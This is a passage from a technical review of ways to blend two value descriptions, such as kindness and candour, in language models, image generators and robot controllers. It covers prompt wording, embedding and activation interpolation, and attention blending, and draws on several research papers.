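| GPT-5 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 89 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 91 | 0 |

Only 2 of the 600 responses were partial compliance, the category that sounds most like a midpoint. The models may still have been able to compromise, since the instructions asked for an extreme, and a gentle message with a little humour could count as a refusal with an alternative. The responses do show that the same words can have very different effects on different models. A developer who added "be brutally candid" to the short-story prompt might get a harsh review from Gemini and a polite counter-offer from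 Claude.

The models also differed before Jalal-Kamali added the conflicting instruction. Claude Opus 4.7 responded to 60 of the 100 plain requests with a clarifying question and Llama to 42, while no other model did so more than 5 times. With the added instruction, the judges did not classify any model's response as a clarifying question.

### Whether the same stance gives the same answer

A model that accepts a value may still apply it differently when the wording changes. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, tested this with four moral dilemmas. In one, candour clearly conflicts with kindness. A dying woman with dementia wakes up terrified every morning and asks where her husband is. He died five years ago, but her child tells her he is at the grocery store.

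For each dilemma, the researchers wrote three prompts from the standpoint of each of three ethical theories and gave them to Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Mistral 7B. With Gemini's help, they translated the replies into logical statements and checked each pair for contradictions. In the dementia case, 7 of the 9 pairs (78%) conflicted when the prompts were based on moral duties.

That was the worst result by far. Across all dilemmas and theories, 19 of 108 pairs conflicted, and two thirds of the combinations of model, dilemma and theory had no conflicts. The 78% probably also overstates the problem. In one of the three prompts, lying to the mother violates a duty to tell the truth. In another, telling her the truth puts a rigid rule above the duty to protect her. Both end with "Is this morally correct?", but "this" refers to a different act in each.

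Nokhiz and colleagues also count fairly mild differences as conflicts. In their worked example, both of Llama's replies call the situation complex and accept that a lie may be compassionate. They count as conflicting because one makes the answer depend on motives and consequences, while the other makes it depend on weighing honesty against harm. Most people would call that a change of emphasis, but it matters to a developer trying to hold a model at one point between two values.

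### Ambiguity, switching and self-contradiction

If the instruction "give tact and frankness equal weight" produces poor replies to the short story, the instruction may be ambiguous, the model may be switching between the values from one case to the next, or individual replies may contradict themselves. These causes can produce similar average scores but have different remedies.

When the model follows a reasonable reading of an ambiguous instruction but not the one the developer intended, the developer can fix the problem by writing a clearer instruction. For example, "equal weight" could mean as many sentences of praise as of criticism, or that neither value should ever override the other. The word "moderately" in Tabach's experiment is probably another example, since it can describe either the size of a change or a general restraint.

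Switching means the model follows kindness in one reply and candour in another. The one-sided responses in *Silent Arbitration* are the best evidence that models pick one value when a prompt gives them two. This can be appropriate, since the user's circumstances may call for one value over the other. Switching becomes a fault when nothing relevant has changed, as when the words "dramatically" and "drastically" led Claude Haiku to opposite decisions.

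The most obvious failure is a reply that contradicts itself, and some of the clearest cases involve language rather than values. *Who is In Charge?* (2025) describes a model that received one instruction to write only in English and another to write only in French. It wrote a long passage in French, then drifted into English. In another test, the researchers reversed the two instructions and added a steering vector to the model's activations. The model then wrote in English but included the sentence "I can only respond in French". The paper calls this response more balanced because it acknowledges both instructions, but the quoted sentence is false because it is itself in English. A judge who only checked whether both values were present could similarly give a good score to a review that called a story flawless and then said its plot went nowhere.

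These are single examples, so they show that such replies occur but not how often. A reply can also put two views next to each other without contradicting itself, just as a review can praise the dialogue and criticize the plot.

To find the cause, a developer can send the same prompt and story many times, then repeat this with several paraphrases of the prompt. If the replies agree under each wording but differ between wordings, the instruction is probably ambiguous. If they split into kind and blunt groups under a single wording, the model is switching. To find contradictions, the developer has to read each reply in full.

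### Comparing an internal blend with the worded midpoint

The worded midpoint is therefore a range of behaviour rather than a point. Suppose a developer tries five phrasings of "give tact and frankness equal weight", and the model mentions the weak plot in 35 to 60 of 100 replies, depending on the phrasing. If averaging the activations for kindness and candour leads to 50 mentions, the internal blend is within that range. Its difference from the phrasing that gave 35 is not reason enough alone to reject it.

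If the internal blend led to 95 mentions, its disagreement with the worded blends would be harder to dismiss, although the model might be misreading all five phrasings in the same way. Agreement is also limited evidence, because a poor blend can fall within a worded range this wide by luck.

An internal blend might be more precise than words. Claude Haiku treated four different degree words as the same instruction, whereas a developer can set the blending weight to 0.1, 0.15 or 0.2. Whether the model's behaviour changes in equally small steps depends on where in the model the blending happens.

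## Blending the embeddings of words and sentences

Embeddings are the first place where a developer can set the blending weight to exactly 0.1 or 0.15. Arithmetic on embeddings is older than today's language models. The step from "king" to "queen" mentioned earlier dates from 2013, when Tomas Mikolov and colleagues subtracted the embedding of "man" from that of "king", added that of "woman" and found that the closest word to the result was "queen". In steering terms, they moved "king" in the direction that leads from "man" to "woman".

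Adding and subtracting word embeddings is less reliable than it sounds. Programs that calculate "king" minus "man" plus "woman" usually exclude those three words from the possible answers. Without that exclusion, the closest word is often "king" itself, because the step from "man" to "woman" is fairly short.

Researchers then tried blending whole sentences with an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which one compresses a sentence into a single list of numbers and the other turns the list back into a sentence. In *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*, Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2015) decoded points on the line between two sentences' lists. With an ordinary autoencoder, the first sentence changed abruptly into the second, and the sentences in between were ungrammatical. A variational autoencoder did better because its training adds noise to the lists, so the points around and between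 known sentences also have to decode into something sensible.

*Optimus* (2020) compares the variational and ordinary versions on a path from "the little girl plays with the toys" to "there are children watching a train". In eleven steps, the variational version produces ten different sentences, with "the children are playing in the playground" at the midpoint. The ordinary version produces six and reaches the final sentence at w = 0.7. Language models are closer to the ordinary version in this respect, because their usual training doesn't reward them for handling points between tokens.

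Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, blended sentences in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, without retraining it. For each sentence, they searched for a vector that made the model write that sentence when added to its activations. They then blended the vectors for two restaurant reviews, moving from one that said "all was hot and good" to one that called a turkey sandwich "kinda blah". At w = 0.7 the model called the sandwich "pretty darn good", and at 0.8 it called it "kinda blah". The topic changed before the verdict, which flipped between two neighbouring steps.

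Another path went from a sentence about a restaurant's great food to one about being young. At w = 0.3 and 0.4, the model wrote "four years ago", which is about neither food nor youth. The researchers suggest that the phrase combines the "four" in the restaurant's name with the second sentence's reference to time.

These vectors worked best in the middle layers, where the model reproduced the target sentences almost perfectly. When Subramani and colleagues added them to the embeddings instead, the score for matching the target fell to 34 out of 100. Vectors can score higher at the embedding layer if they get their own positions, like extra words at the start of the prompt. One such vector scored about 82 and ten scored about 99.

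### Lengths, positions and shrinkage

Averaging two prompts is harder than averaging two words. If a developer averages "protect people's feelings" and "say exactly what you think" position by position, they mix "protect" with "say", "people's" with "exactly" and "feelings" with "what", and have nothing to mix with "you" and "think".

*Efficient Embedding-based Synthetic Data Generation for Complex Reasoning Tasks* (Jayaraman, Fokoue and colleagues, 2026) fills the missing positions with zeros. *Token-to-Token Alignment of Text Embeddings for Semantic Blending* (2026) addresses the same problem in image generators by giving the two descriptions a common structure and matching similar tokens before averaging them. A developer could also avoid the problem by writing descriptions that differ in a single word, such as "put feelings first" and "put honesty first".

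Averaging also makes vectors shorter. Take two perpendicular vectors of length 1, a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1). Their midpoint is (0.5, 0.5), and its length is √(0.25 + 0.25), or about 0.71. In general, the midpoint of two vectors of length 1 at an angle θ has length cos(θ/2). The midpoint is about 3% shorter than the original vectors when they are 30° apart, and its length is zero when they point in opposite directions.

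The simplest repair is to renormalise, which means dividing the midpoint by its own length. Here that gives (0.71, 0.71). Spherical interpolation follows the arc between the two vectors instead of the straight line:

[sin((1 − w)θ) / sin θ] a + [sin(wθ) / sin θ] b

For vectors of equal length, the two methods agree at the midpoint but not elsewhere. At w = 0.25 in this example, spherical interpolation turns the vector by 22.5°, a quarter of the way, while the renormalised straight line turns it by 18.4°.

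Unequal lengths cause a larger distortion. If a is (1, 0) and b is (0, 3), the ordinary midpoint is (0.5, 1.5), which is 72° from a, out of the 90° between a and b. A blending weight of 0.5 therefore turns the direction about 80% of the way to b. Spherical interpolation avoids this by calculating the direction first and setting the length separately.

Kawamura, Kawaguchi and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking Soft Tokens for Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models*, had to deal with both distortions. Diffusion language models fill in many blanks at once, over several rounds, rather than writing from left to right. The researchers represented each undecided blank as a blend of the embedding for "blank" and the average embedding of the likeliest words. The embeddings of the likeliest words pointed in fairly similar directions, so an ordinary average was good enough. But that average was nearly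 perpendicular to the "blank" embedding, so they blended those two with spherical interpolation. This gave better results than straight-line blending on maths and coding tests across four models.

In these models, as in many others, each attention and feed-forward part rescales its input to a standard length, so shrinking an embedding does less harm than pointing it in the wrong direction. It still does some harm, because each part adds its update to the original, unscaled list of numbers, and a shortened embedding contributes less to that sum.

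With zero padding, rescaling should also make part of the candour description appear almost as soon as the developer moves the weight away from 0. At w = 0.01, the padded blend contains "you" and "think" at one hundredth of their normal length but in their normal direction, and the first layer would scale them back up to almost full strength.

### Between apples and bananas

Marro and colleagues avoided the alignment problem in their experiments with "apples" and "bananas" by changing one word in an otherwise fixed sentence. They tested six models with roughly 7 to 14 billion parameters and recorded the probability of each possible next word.

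When the question was "Are ___ red?", with the blend in the gap, the answer moved smoothly from yes to no as the blend moved from apples to bananas. When the question was whether the blend was a fruit, the answer was yes throughout. A good blend should behave this way, changing only what differs between the endpoints. A blend of "cats" and "dogs" was likewise always an animal, but whether it meowed depended on its position between the two.

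The most striking result came from the prompt "The most common colour of ___ is". In the middle, between apples and bananas, the likely answer was "green" for Llama 3, Gemma 1, Mistral and to some extent Gemma 2. Marro and colleagues conclude that these models represent a fruit between apples and bananas that is neither red nor yellow. But green is a colour that both apples and bananas can have, whereas the colour between red and yellow is orange.

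A larger test covered 50 pairs of objects with four yes-or-no questions each, such as "Can apples be eaten raw?" The researchers excluded cases in which the two sentences had different numbers of tokens, about 40% of the total. In 21% of the remaining cases (10% for Gemma 2 and 32% for Llama 3), the probability of "yes" or "no" at some point on the path was at least 0.05 outside the range set by the endpoints. So even when two nouns are similar, blending them fairly often produces a probability that isn't between those of the endpoints.

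The output also changed less gradually than "smoothly" suggests. Marro and colleagues measured the steepest slope on each path relative to the total change. With w running from 0 to 1, an even change would score 1, and the average was 6.2. The output is still continuous, but much of the change can happen in a small part of the range.

Their test that came closest to blending two rules used logical operators. "A AND B" is true only if both parts are true, "A OR B" if at least one is, and "A XOR B" if exactly one is. The researchers blended AND with OR, AND with XOR, AND with NAND (the opposite of AND), and OR with NOR (the opposite of OR). They report that the blends produced "fuzzy" operators, whose answers are best described by a value between false and true.

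If A is true and B is false, AND gives false and OR gives true, so a fuzzy blend of the two might make "true" 50% likely. If A and B are both true, AND and OR both give true, so the blend should too. Likewise, a blend of kindness and candour should praise an excellent story, because both descriptions call for praise.

This is encouraging, but it isn't strong evidence. The models often got the ordinary operators wrong, so the endpoints were already unreliable. And an operator that makes "true" 50% likely is fuzzy only on average, since each answer is still either "true" or "false".

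### Whether both words survive the layers

A model could combine two blended words in at least two ways that give different midpoints. Suppose that after "apples" the next word is "red" with probability 0.70, "green" with 0.25 and "yellow" with 0.05, and that "bananas" swaps the figures for red and yellow. Averaging the probabilities gives red and yellow 0.375 each and green 0.25. Multiplying them, taking the square root and rescaling the results to sum to 1 gives green 0.40 and the other two 0.30 each. Multiplication favours a next word that is moderately likely after both words over one that is very likely after only one of them.

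In all four models that Kawamura and colleagues tested, the predictions were closer to the multiplicative mixture than to the additive one. For LLaDA, the distance was 0.04 from the multiplicative mixture and 0.21 from the additive one, where 0 means identical predictions. If ordinary language models combine blended embeddings in a similar way, that would explain the green fruit. It would also suggest that blending could work for the short story. A tactful critique is compatible with both kindness and candour, so a blend could favour it even if neither description alone made it the most likely reply.

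Evidence from another kind of blend is less favourable. In soft thinking, the program feeds a reasoning model an average of the embeddings of the likely next words at each step, weighted by their probabilities, instead of the embedding of one chosen word. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, examined nearly a million such steps in QwQ-32B, a reasoning model. The model's predictions after a blend were almost the same as those after the most heavily weighted word alone, and often almost entirely different from those after the second most heavily weighted word.

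The top word may have had most of the weight in many of those blends. Wu and colleagues therefore also picked steps where the two words led to different continuations, and set the weights to 0.6 and 0.4 by hand. They converted the activations at each layer into words to see which continuation the model was preparing. Both continuations were present in the first two or three layers, but in later layers the first word's took over and the second word's faded.

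Multiplication can explain part of this. If each of two words makes its own continuation 99.9% likely, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give the more heavily weighted word's continuation a probability of about 80%, and weights of 0.7 and 0.3 give it 94%. This rule gives a compromise when the two words share an acceptable answer and a fairly sharp switch when they don't. But Wu and colleagues found a more complete takeover than this calculation predicts, so some other process in the layers probably contributes.

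For kindness and candour, the outcome would then depend on whether the model can find a reply that suits both. It can give a tactful opinion in a paragraph, but neither answer to "Is my story good, yes or no?" suits both values, so a small change in the blending weight near the midpoint could reverse its reply.

### A middle meaning or a splice

Next-word probabilities say little about what a blended sentence means. A sentence encoder makes this easier to study because it turns a sentence of any length into one list of numbers, which a decoder can turn back into text. Kersting, Castelli and colleagues (2026), in *Text Corpora as Concept Fields*, used an encoder called SONAR to decode points between pairs of sentences. These are two of their paths:

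| w | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | I like to run in the park. | Terrible food, slow service |
| 0.25 | I like to run in the park. | Terrible food, slow service |
| 0.5 | I like to walk in the park. | Excellent food, slow service |
| 0.75 | I like to walk in the library. | Excellent food, quick service |
| 1 | I like to walk in the library. | Excellent food, prompt service |

The entries for the second pair are shortened, but each decoded text was a complete and grammatical sentence. Kersting and colleagues take the midpoints as evidence of intermediate meaning, but the midpoint sentences look more like splices of the two originals. "Run" became "walk" at one point on the path and "park" became "library" at another, with no intermediate activity such as jogging or intermediate place such as a garden. Similarly, the food changed from terrible to excellent with no step such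 as "decent" between them, while the service stayed slow.

A star rating would hide this, because excellent food with slow service might well get three stars out of five. The equivalent for a short story would be a review that calls the dialogue brilliant and the plot hopeless. Its overall tone is intermediate, but its praise of the stiff dialogue is as false as anything the kindness description would produce alone. A tactful critique would describe both faults accurately and gently.

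Blending the embeddings of longer sentences can produce incoherent text. In one pair, the first sentence describes careful planning that made a journey a success, and the second describes careless preparation that ruined it. A point near the middle decoded to a sentence about preparation that "was not aware of any substantial obstacle arrangements, which were consequently timeless". The decoded sentence also kept the second sentence's ending, in which the expedition fails. Value descriptions are often longer than these sentences, and they usually contain conditions and exceptions that blending could attach to the wrong clause.

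Kersting and colleagues had more success with passages that differed only in intensity, whose averages decoded to coherent text of intermediate intensity. That may be the best case for this method, since a mild and an intense version of the same passage lie on one scale. "Be candid" and "be brutally candid" also lie on one scale, but kindness and candour don't.

They also give an example of negation, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in exactly the same direction. Changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" in a long sentence gave a similarity of 0.96 with the original, while changing it to "may not be available", which reverses the meaning, gave 0.98. The embeddings of "lie to spare the writer's feelings" and "do not lie to spare the writer's feelings" may therefore be close together, and a short path between them would have to cross from one policy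 to its opposite.

Jayaraman and colleagues use sentence blends to generate synthetic data. They average the embeddings of two maths problems, place the result after an instruction to copy the text, and let the model generate an output. A stronger model then receives both original problems and this output, called a "partial example", with instructions to write a new problem that lies between the two and to turn the partial example into a legitimate one.

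After training on 500 of the new problems, Mistral 7B solved 62% of a set of school maths questions, compared with 35% after training on 500 problems that the stronger model had based on randomly chosen examples. But the method also picks its starting examples from topics that are rare in the training data, and it gives the stronger model two examples instead of one, so the blending might explain little of the gain. The paper prints none of the copied-out blends, but a second model has to repair them, which suggests they don't reliably make sense as they are.

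### Prompts with no words

Soft prompts are another reason to expect surprises between word embeddings. To make one, a developer places extra embeddings before the user's text and trains them until the model does a task well. The trained embeddings usually don't match the embedding of any token.

Patel, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* that when a developer replaces each trained embedding with the nearest token, the resulting text is gibberish and the prompt loses the improvement it gained from training. They suggest two causes: tokens are so sparse in the embedding space that the nearest one is usually far away, and the model never saw the regions between tokens during training, so its behaviour there may be very uneven.

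A newer and larger experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a soft prompt of 256 embeddings to make a model predict words as a better-trained version of it did on maths problems. The soft prompt closed 86.8% of the gap between the two models' predictions, mainly by making the weaker model check its intermediate results. Written instructions to check and verify closed at most 2.1%. Across six models, between 84% and 100% of the trained embeddings were still closest to the token they started from, so reading those tokens would reveal nothing about what the prompt did.

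*Prompt Waywardness* (2021) proposes an extreme version of this. It hypothesizes that for any task and any text, some soft prompt has that text as its nearest tokens and still does the task almost as well as the best soft prompt. For example, a soft prompt whose nearest tokens are "protect people's feelings" could make the model sort film reviews.

Trained prompts differ from averages, because training can reach unusual points that a straight line between two descriptions would miss. Still, these results show that a developer can't find out what a midpoint means by looking up the words nearest to it, and has to test what the model does. They also give some reason for hope, since embeddings between words can evidently direct a model in ways that no written instruction has matched.

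Zhang and colleagues combined several soft prompts by placing them one after another instead of averaging them, much as a developer might include both value descriptions in a prompt. Four soft prompts trained separately for maths, coding, science and following instructions scored an average of 67.8 across the four areas when combined, against 65.4 when each was used alone in its own area. Placing prompts one after another avoids misaligned positions and shrinkage, but it has no blending weight, so the developer can't ask for 30% of one and 70% of the other.

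### From nouns to values

Marro and colleagues' results apply best to value descriptions that resemble their sentences. If a model has a single token for "feelings" and a single token for "honesty", a developer could blend "put feelings first" and "put honesty first" at that one position and leave the rest of the instruction intact. The blend would also be where a noun normally goes. The model would probably still write fluent feedback on the short story, with the probability of its opening words changing continuously with w.

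Whether the feedback would be tactful is much less certain. The experiments with fruit recorded only the next word, while a review has hundreds. If a reply opens with "I loved this", the model will tend to continue kindly, even if a blunt opening was just as likely. So the probabilities for the first word could change gradually while each full reply is still entirely kind or entirely blunt. This is a prediction, because none of these studies blended two value descriptions at the embeddings and then examined the full replies.

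Full sentences are harder to blend because they bring back the problem of alignment and, judging by the SONAR evidence, the risk of splices. Compressing each description into a single embedding would avoid the difference in length. *Concept Tokens* (2026) does this for concepts by training one new embedding on written definitions. It worked well for the Eiffel Tower, which the model already knew. For an invented tower in Montevideo, the embedding conveyed that it was a large and culturally important landmark in Uruguay, but the model's answers about the city varied between Montevideo and Buenos Aires.

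Any language model has been trained on a great deal of text about kindness and candour, so they are probably more like the Eiffel Tower, but a developer's own version of them may not be. If the description says "be candid, but never mention spelling to a child", a single embedding might keep the candour and lose the exception. One endpoint of the blend would then be a value the developer never described.

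## Blending prompts in image generators and robot controllers

Most of the experiments on language models examined only the next word or a single sentence. With image generators and robot controllers, researchers have blended two prompts and judged the finished result. A person can look at the picture, and a simulator can record whether the robot completed its task. The same blending formula applies because these systems also receive a written prompt as a list of embeddings.

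### How a prompt shapes a picture

Most of these image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove a little of it at each of perhaps 25 steps until a picture remains. A number called the seed determines the starting noise. At every step, the generator uses the prompt through cross-attention. Each patch of the unfinished picture has a list of numbers called a query, and each token of the prompt has two lists, a key and a value (unrelated to values like kindness). The generator compares the patch's query with every key, converts the matches into weights with softmax, and computes the weighted sum of the tokens' values. With the prompt "a cat on a red sofa", "red" and "sofa" will probably get most of the weight in a patch where the sofa is forming.

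The embeddings come from a text encoder, a separate model that processes the whole prompt, so they are closer to a language model's activations than to the context-free embeddings at its input. Some recent generators use an ordinary language model, such as Qwen3 8B, as the text encoder.

Deckers, Peters and Potthast (2023) noted in *Manipulating Embeddings of Stable Diffusion Prompts* that Stable Diffusion, a widely used open image generator, produced corrupted pictures when the length of a prompt's embedding fell outside a certain range. Averaging shortens vectors, so a plain midpoint could fall outside that range. Restoring the length or using spherical interpolation avoided the problem.

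### Why the pictures in between go wrong

Correcting the length doesn't guarantee a sensible picture. *Attention Interpolation for Text-to-Image Diffusion* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) showed that blending two prompts' embeddings is mathematically the same as blending their keys and values in cross-attention. But the generator also uses self-attention, in which each patch of the picture draws on the others, and blending the text doesn't directly control this.

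The researchers compared the two kinds of attention by generating pictures from pairs of prompts, such as a cat and a dog wearing sunglasses, and then regenerating one picture with keys and values from the other. Swapping the keys and values in self-attention reproduced the other picture's layout almost exactly, but swapping them in cross-attention did not. They concluded that text embeddings constrain the layout too weakly, so the pictures in between can resemble neither endpoint. One sequence of pictures from an apple to a bed included what they call "a messy sketch".

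The pictures also changed unevenly. When He and colleagues increased w from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, one step often changed the picture much more than the others.

Their remedy also blends the keys and values in self-attention. The "inner" version averages the two sets of keys and values and then runs attention once. The "outer" version runs attention separately for each set and averages the results. Between "banana" and "pen", the inner version produced a pen shaped like a banana, while the outer version produced a banana laid out like the pen. Averaging the keys averages the match scores before softmax, and this has the effect of multiplying the two sets of attention weights together, much like the multiplicative mixtures of next words that favoured a green fruit.

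The researchers also let each picture attend to its own patches, to keep it realistic, and chose more blending weights from the part of the path where pictures change fastest. On pairs of simple nouns, the outer version lowered the pictures' score on a standard measure of unrealism from 118 to 51. Across 320 human judgements, raters preferred the plain embedding blend about 9% of the time for similar pairs, such as a dog and a cat, and about 1% or less for other kinds of pairs.

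The remedy improved the pictures more than it evened out the path. With evenly spaced weights, the outer version scored 0.62 on a scale where 1 means perfectly even change, against 0.75 for the plain blend. Choosing the weights raised the outer version's score to 0.78, but this only relabels the points along the path and doesn't change the path itself.

Each endpoint in these experiments also had its own seed, and the researchers blended the starting noise along with the text. Some of the drift in layout may therefore come from the noise. *Which Way from B to A* (2025) keeps the seed fixed to isolate the effect of the prompt. Stable Diffusion ignores the order of the embeddings it receives, so there is no need to average the tokens position by position. The paper therefore treats each prompt as an unordered cloud of points and uses optimal transport, which matches the two clouds with the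 least total movement.

*Token-to-Token Alignment of Text Embeddings for Semantic Blending* attributes most of the trouble to mismatched token positions, which can occur even when two prompts describe the same scene. In a picture-editing test, a direct blend scored 0.19 for changing the picture in the requested direction. Rewriting the prompts to a common structure raised this only to 0.20, and matching the embeddings without rewriting lowered it to 0.05. Doing both raised it to 0.39. The generator was also given the original picture in this test, which probably helped it keep the layout, so the result is compatible with He and colleagues' explanation, and a blend can have both faults.

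A simpler method can work when only one attribute changes. Ekin and Gandelsman (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering*, had a language model write 100 pairs of prompts that differed in one respect, such as whether a person was smiling or frowning. They averaged the differences between the relevant words' embeddings and added multiples of this average to a new prompt's embeddings. Within a range, larger multiples produced a gradually stronger smile. Below that range almost nothing changed, and above it other parts of the picture changed too.

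When the example pairs contrasted young women with old men, making a person look older also changed their gender. Similarly, if a developer's kind replies all respond to good stories and the candid ones to bad stories, the resulting "candour" direction could partly represent how bad the story is. The generator must also be able to produce both endpoints. Ekin and Gandelsman couldn't move from five-fingered to six-fingered hands because the generator drew five fingers whichever number they requested. A language model that never writes a blunt review would pose the same problem for blending kindness with candour.

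### Four ways to combine two concepts

Unlike a weak smile and a strong one, a lion and a cat have no obvious scale between them. In *Blending concepts with text-to-image diffusion models*, Olearo, Longari and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of combining such pairs in Stable Diffusion 1.4, an old version of the image generator. Averaging takes the midpoint of the two prompts' embeddings. Switching uses one prompt for the early steps of generation and the other for the rest. Alternating changes prompts at every step. Splitting gives one prompt to the part of the network that compresses the picture and the other to the part that rebuilds it.

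The researchers made one picture with each method for 22 pairs of prompts, using the same seed for all four. They asked 100 people aged 19 to 25 to rank the pictures by whether both concepts were recognizable, whether they formed a single hybrid, and whether the result looked coherent. These are the average ranks, where 1 is best and 4 is worst:

| Kind of pair | Example | Averaging | Switching | Alternating | Splitting |
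|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind of thing | Lion and cat | 2.24 | 2.23 | 2.54 | 2.99 |
| Different kinds | Banana and shoes | 2.76 | 2.27 | 2.35 | 2.62 |
| Parts of a compound word | Tea and pot | 2.79 | 2.36 | 2.48 | 2.38 |
| Portrait and painting | A man and *The Scream* | 3.23 | 2.52 | 1.82 | 2.43 |
| Landmarks | Tower of Pisa and Big Ben | 2.90 | 2.20 | 2.38 | 2.52 |
| All pairs | | 2.75 | 2.32 | 2.33 | 2.60 |

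Switching and alternating tied for first overall. Averaging came last except for pairs of the same kind, where it tied with switching. Its midpoints were often close to one endpoint. For example, blending "car" with "lego bricks" gave a car with few or no Lego details.

Results for individual pairs were less predictable. Participants clearly preferred averaging for a turtle and broccoli, giving it an average rank of 1.44, but they ranked it 3.44 on average for a rocket and a carrot. The two prompts' embeddings are about as similar in one pair as in the other, so similarity doesn't explain the difference. The choice of random seed might explain it, because participants saw only one picture per method for each pair. A hundred raters are enough to establish which of four pictures people prefer, but 22 pairs are fairly weak evidence about which method is better in general.

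Alternating between prompts works in a diffusion model because every step edits the same picture, so the two influences can merge. Following each value in turn across separate replies usually gives one kind reply and one blunt one. Even in a diffusion model, merging is limited because the early steps fix much of the content. When He and colleagues used a prompt for a dog during the first 5 of 25 steps and a prompt for a car afterwards, the generator still drew a dog. The opening words of a review probably have a similar effect, and most language models can't go back and edit them.

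Olearo and colleagues also combined a portrait of a man with "anger", "happiness" or "sadness", which is closer to blending values. All four methods conveyed the emotion. Switching and splitting usually changed the man's expression, while averaging and alternating sometimes replaced the man. Participants didn't rate these pictures. Emotions also have a familiar appearance, which many abstract ideas lack. The researchers left blends of two abstract concepts, such as time and love, for future work.

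### Moving a robot from one instruction to another

A vision-language-action model controls a robot using camera images and a written instruction. In *VLAs are Confined yet Capable of Generalizing to Novel Instructions*, Li (2025) tested one called π0 in a simulator. The model could put cream cheese in a bowl and put the bowl on top of a cabinet, but it failed when told to put the cream cheese on top of the cabinet. Li created 20 such tasks, each combining the start of one familiar task with the end of another, and ran each ten times.

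One of Li's methods blends the embeddings of the two familiar instructions, a and b. At step i of the task, the model receives

(1 − i/λ)a + (i/λ)b

where λ is the number of steps the change takes, usually the average length of a task. The blending weight w is therefore i/λ. If λ is 100, the weight is 0.25 at step 25 and 0.5 at step 50, and it stays at 1 from step 100 onward.

The other method changes the activations. For each familiar task, Li averaged the activations at the instruction's tokens over 20 demonstrations. Calling these averages A and B, the method keeps the new instruction in the prompt and adds

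[(1 − w)A + wB] − [(1 − w)B + wA] = (1 − 2w)(A − B)

This pushes the model towards the first task at the start and towards the second at the end. Halfway through, at w = 0.5, the addition is zero and pushes the model towards neither task.

The table gives the success rates for two sets of ten tasks:

| Method | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| New instruction alone | 2% | 16% |
| Gradual blend of embeddings | 42% | 41% |
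| Abrupt switch between the familiar instructions | 72% | 66% |
| Gradual change to activations | 85% | 81% |
| Both gradual methods together | 85% | 69% |

These large improvements show that the model can do one task after another, not that it can compromise between them. The weight moves from one endpoint to the other as the robot works. The robot first picks up the cheese, as in the first task, and then goes to the cabinet, as in the second. The abrupt switch, which never uses an intermediate embedding, beat the gradual blend by 25 to 30 percentage points, so using intermediate embeddings probably hurt more than it helped.

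Success also doesn't show that the model understood the instructions. Li found that π0 treats "cream cheese" as whatever object is where the cream cheese was during training. Given the embeddings and activations for picking up a wine bottle, it picked up orange juice from the bottle's old place, although the bottle was still within reach. In another test, all four models failed every time when Li moved the target objects to new positions.

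Some robot tasks hardly require an instruction. *LangForce* (2026) reports that a model trained without instructions succeeded on 44.6% of attempts at kitchen tasks, compared with 47.8% for a model trained with them. In Li's experiments, by contrast, replacing the familiar instructions with blanks reduced success from at least 95% to between 16% and 28%, but π0 seems to have used the words mainly to select a memorized movement. By analogy, a language model that learned candour from reviews of badly plotted stories might criticize every story's plot, even when the only fault is the dialogue.

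### From pictures and tasks to values

Developers who blend value descriptions should probably also match related words before averaging them, keep the vectors at a normal length, and check that the model can produce both endpoints. The layout finding by He and colleagues probably has a parallel too, since blending the two descriptions doesn't directly control how a kind opening influences the rest of the review.

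The successes are harder to transfer to value descriptions. A picture can give one animal a lion's mane and a cat's face, and people will accept it as a good hybrid. A review that calls the same story flawless and hopeless also contains recognizable parts of both endpoints, but it contradicts itself. If the user asks whether to submit the story tonight, the answer has to be either to submit it or to wait.

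As in the robot example, a developer could raise the weight on candour as the model writes, so that the review begins with praise and ends with criticism. People often give feedback this way, and it may be useful, but a writer who reads only the first paragraph would see only the praise.

A closer robot test would keep the weight at 0.5 for the whole task and use instructions that allow a compromise, such as "move quickly" and "move carefully". The experimenter could then measure whether the arm moved at a moderate speed throughout or alternated between fast and slow.

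## Moving between two internal states: plateaus, boundaries and curved paths

A developer can also blend two value descriptions in the activations, after the model has started to interpret them. In the basic experiment, the experimenter runs the model on each of two prompts and records the last token's activation after some layer, giving a for the first prompt and b for the second. The experimenter then runs the first prompt again, replaces a with the blend (1 − w)a + wb, and runs the remaining layers. Repeating this for many values of w shows how the output changes between the two prompts.

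If the output changes a little at each step, a blending weight of 0.3 gives the developer a different output from 0.2 or 0.4. But if the output stays the same for most of the way and then jumps, most settings give the same output as kindness or candour alone.

### Flat stretches with a jump between them

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, ran this experiment with 50 values of w on models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. (The residual stream is the running list of numbers that each layer adds to.) They inserted the blend after the first layer and measured how far the model's final activation moved, as a share of the distance between the endpoints.

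One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence ending in "was in". The most likely next words are "quiet" and "a", respectively. In the smallest model, the output hardly changed at first, jumped near the middle, and then hardly changed again. The flat stretches are plateaus, and the jump is the boundary between them. The output changed almost evenly along the whole path between two versions of another sentence, one ending in "a cloud of mist" and the other in "a cloud of dust". Janiak and colleagues interpret this to mean that similar prompts share a stable region of activation space, while dissimilar prompts occupy separate ones.

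A further test used 1,000 pairs of unrelated passages from English books. The jumps were sharper in larger models. They were almost absent in untrained models and sharpened during training. In the larger Qwen2 models, the results for similar and dissimilar prompts also differed less, perhaps because more capable models draw finer distinctions. If this trend continues, today's largest models may jump even between descriptions as close as "be candid" and "be very candid".

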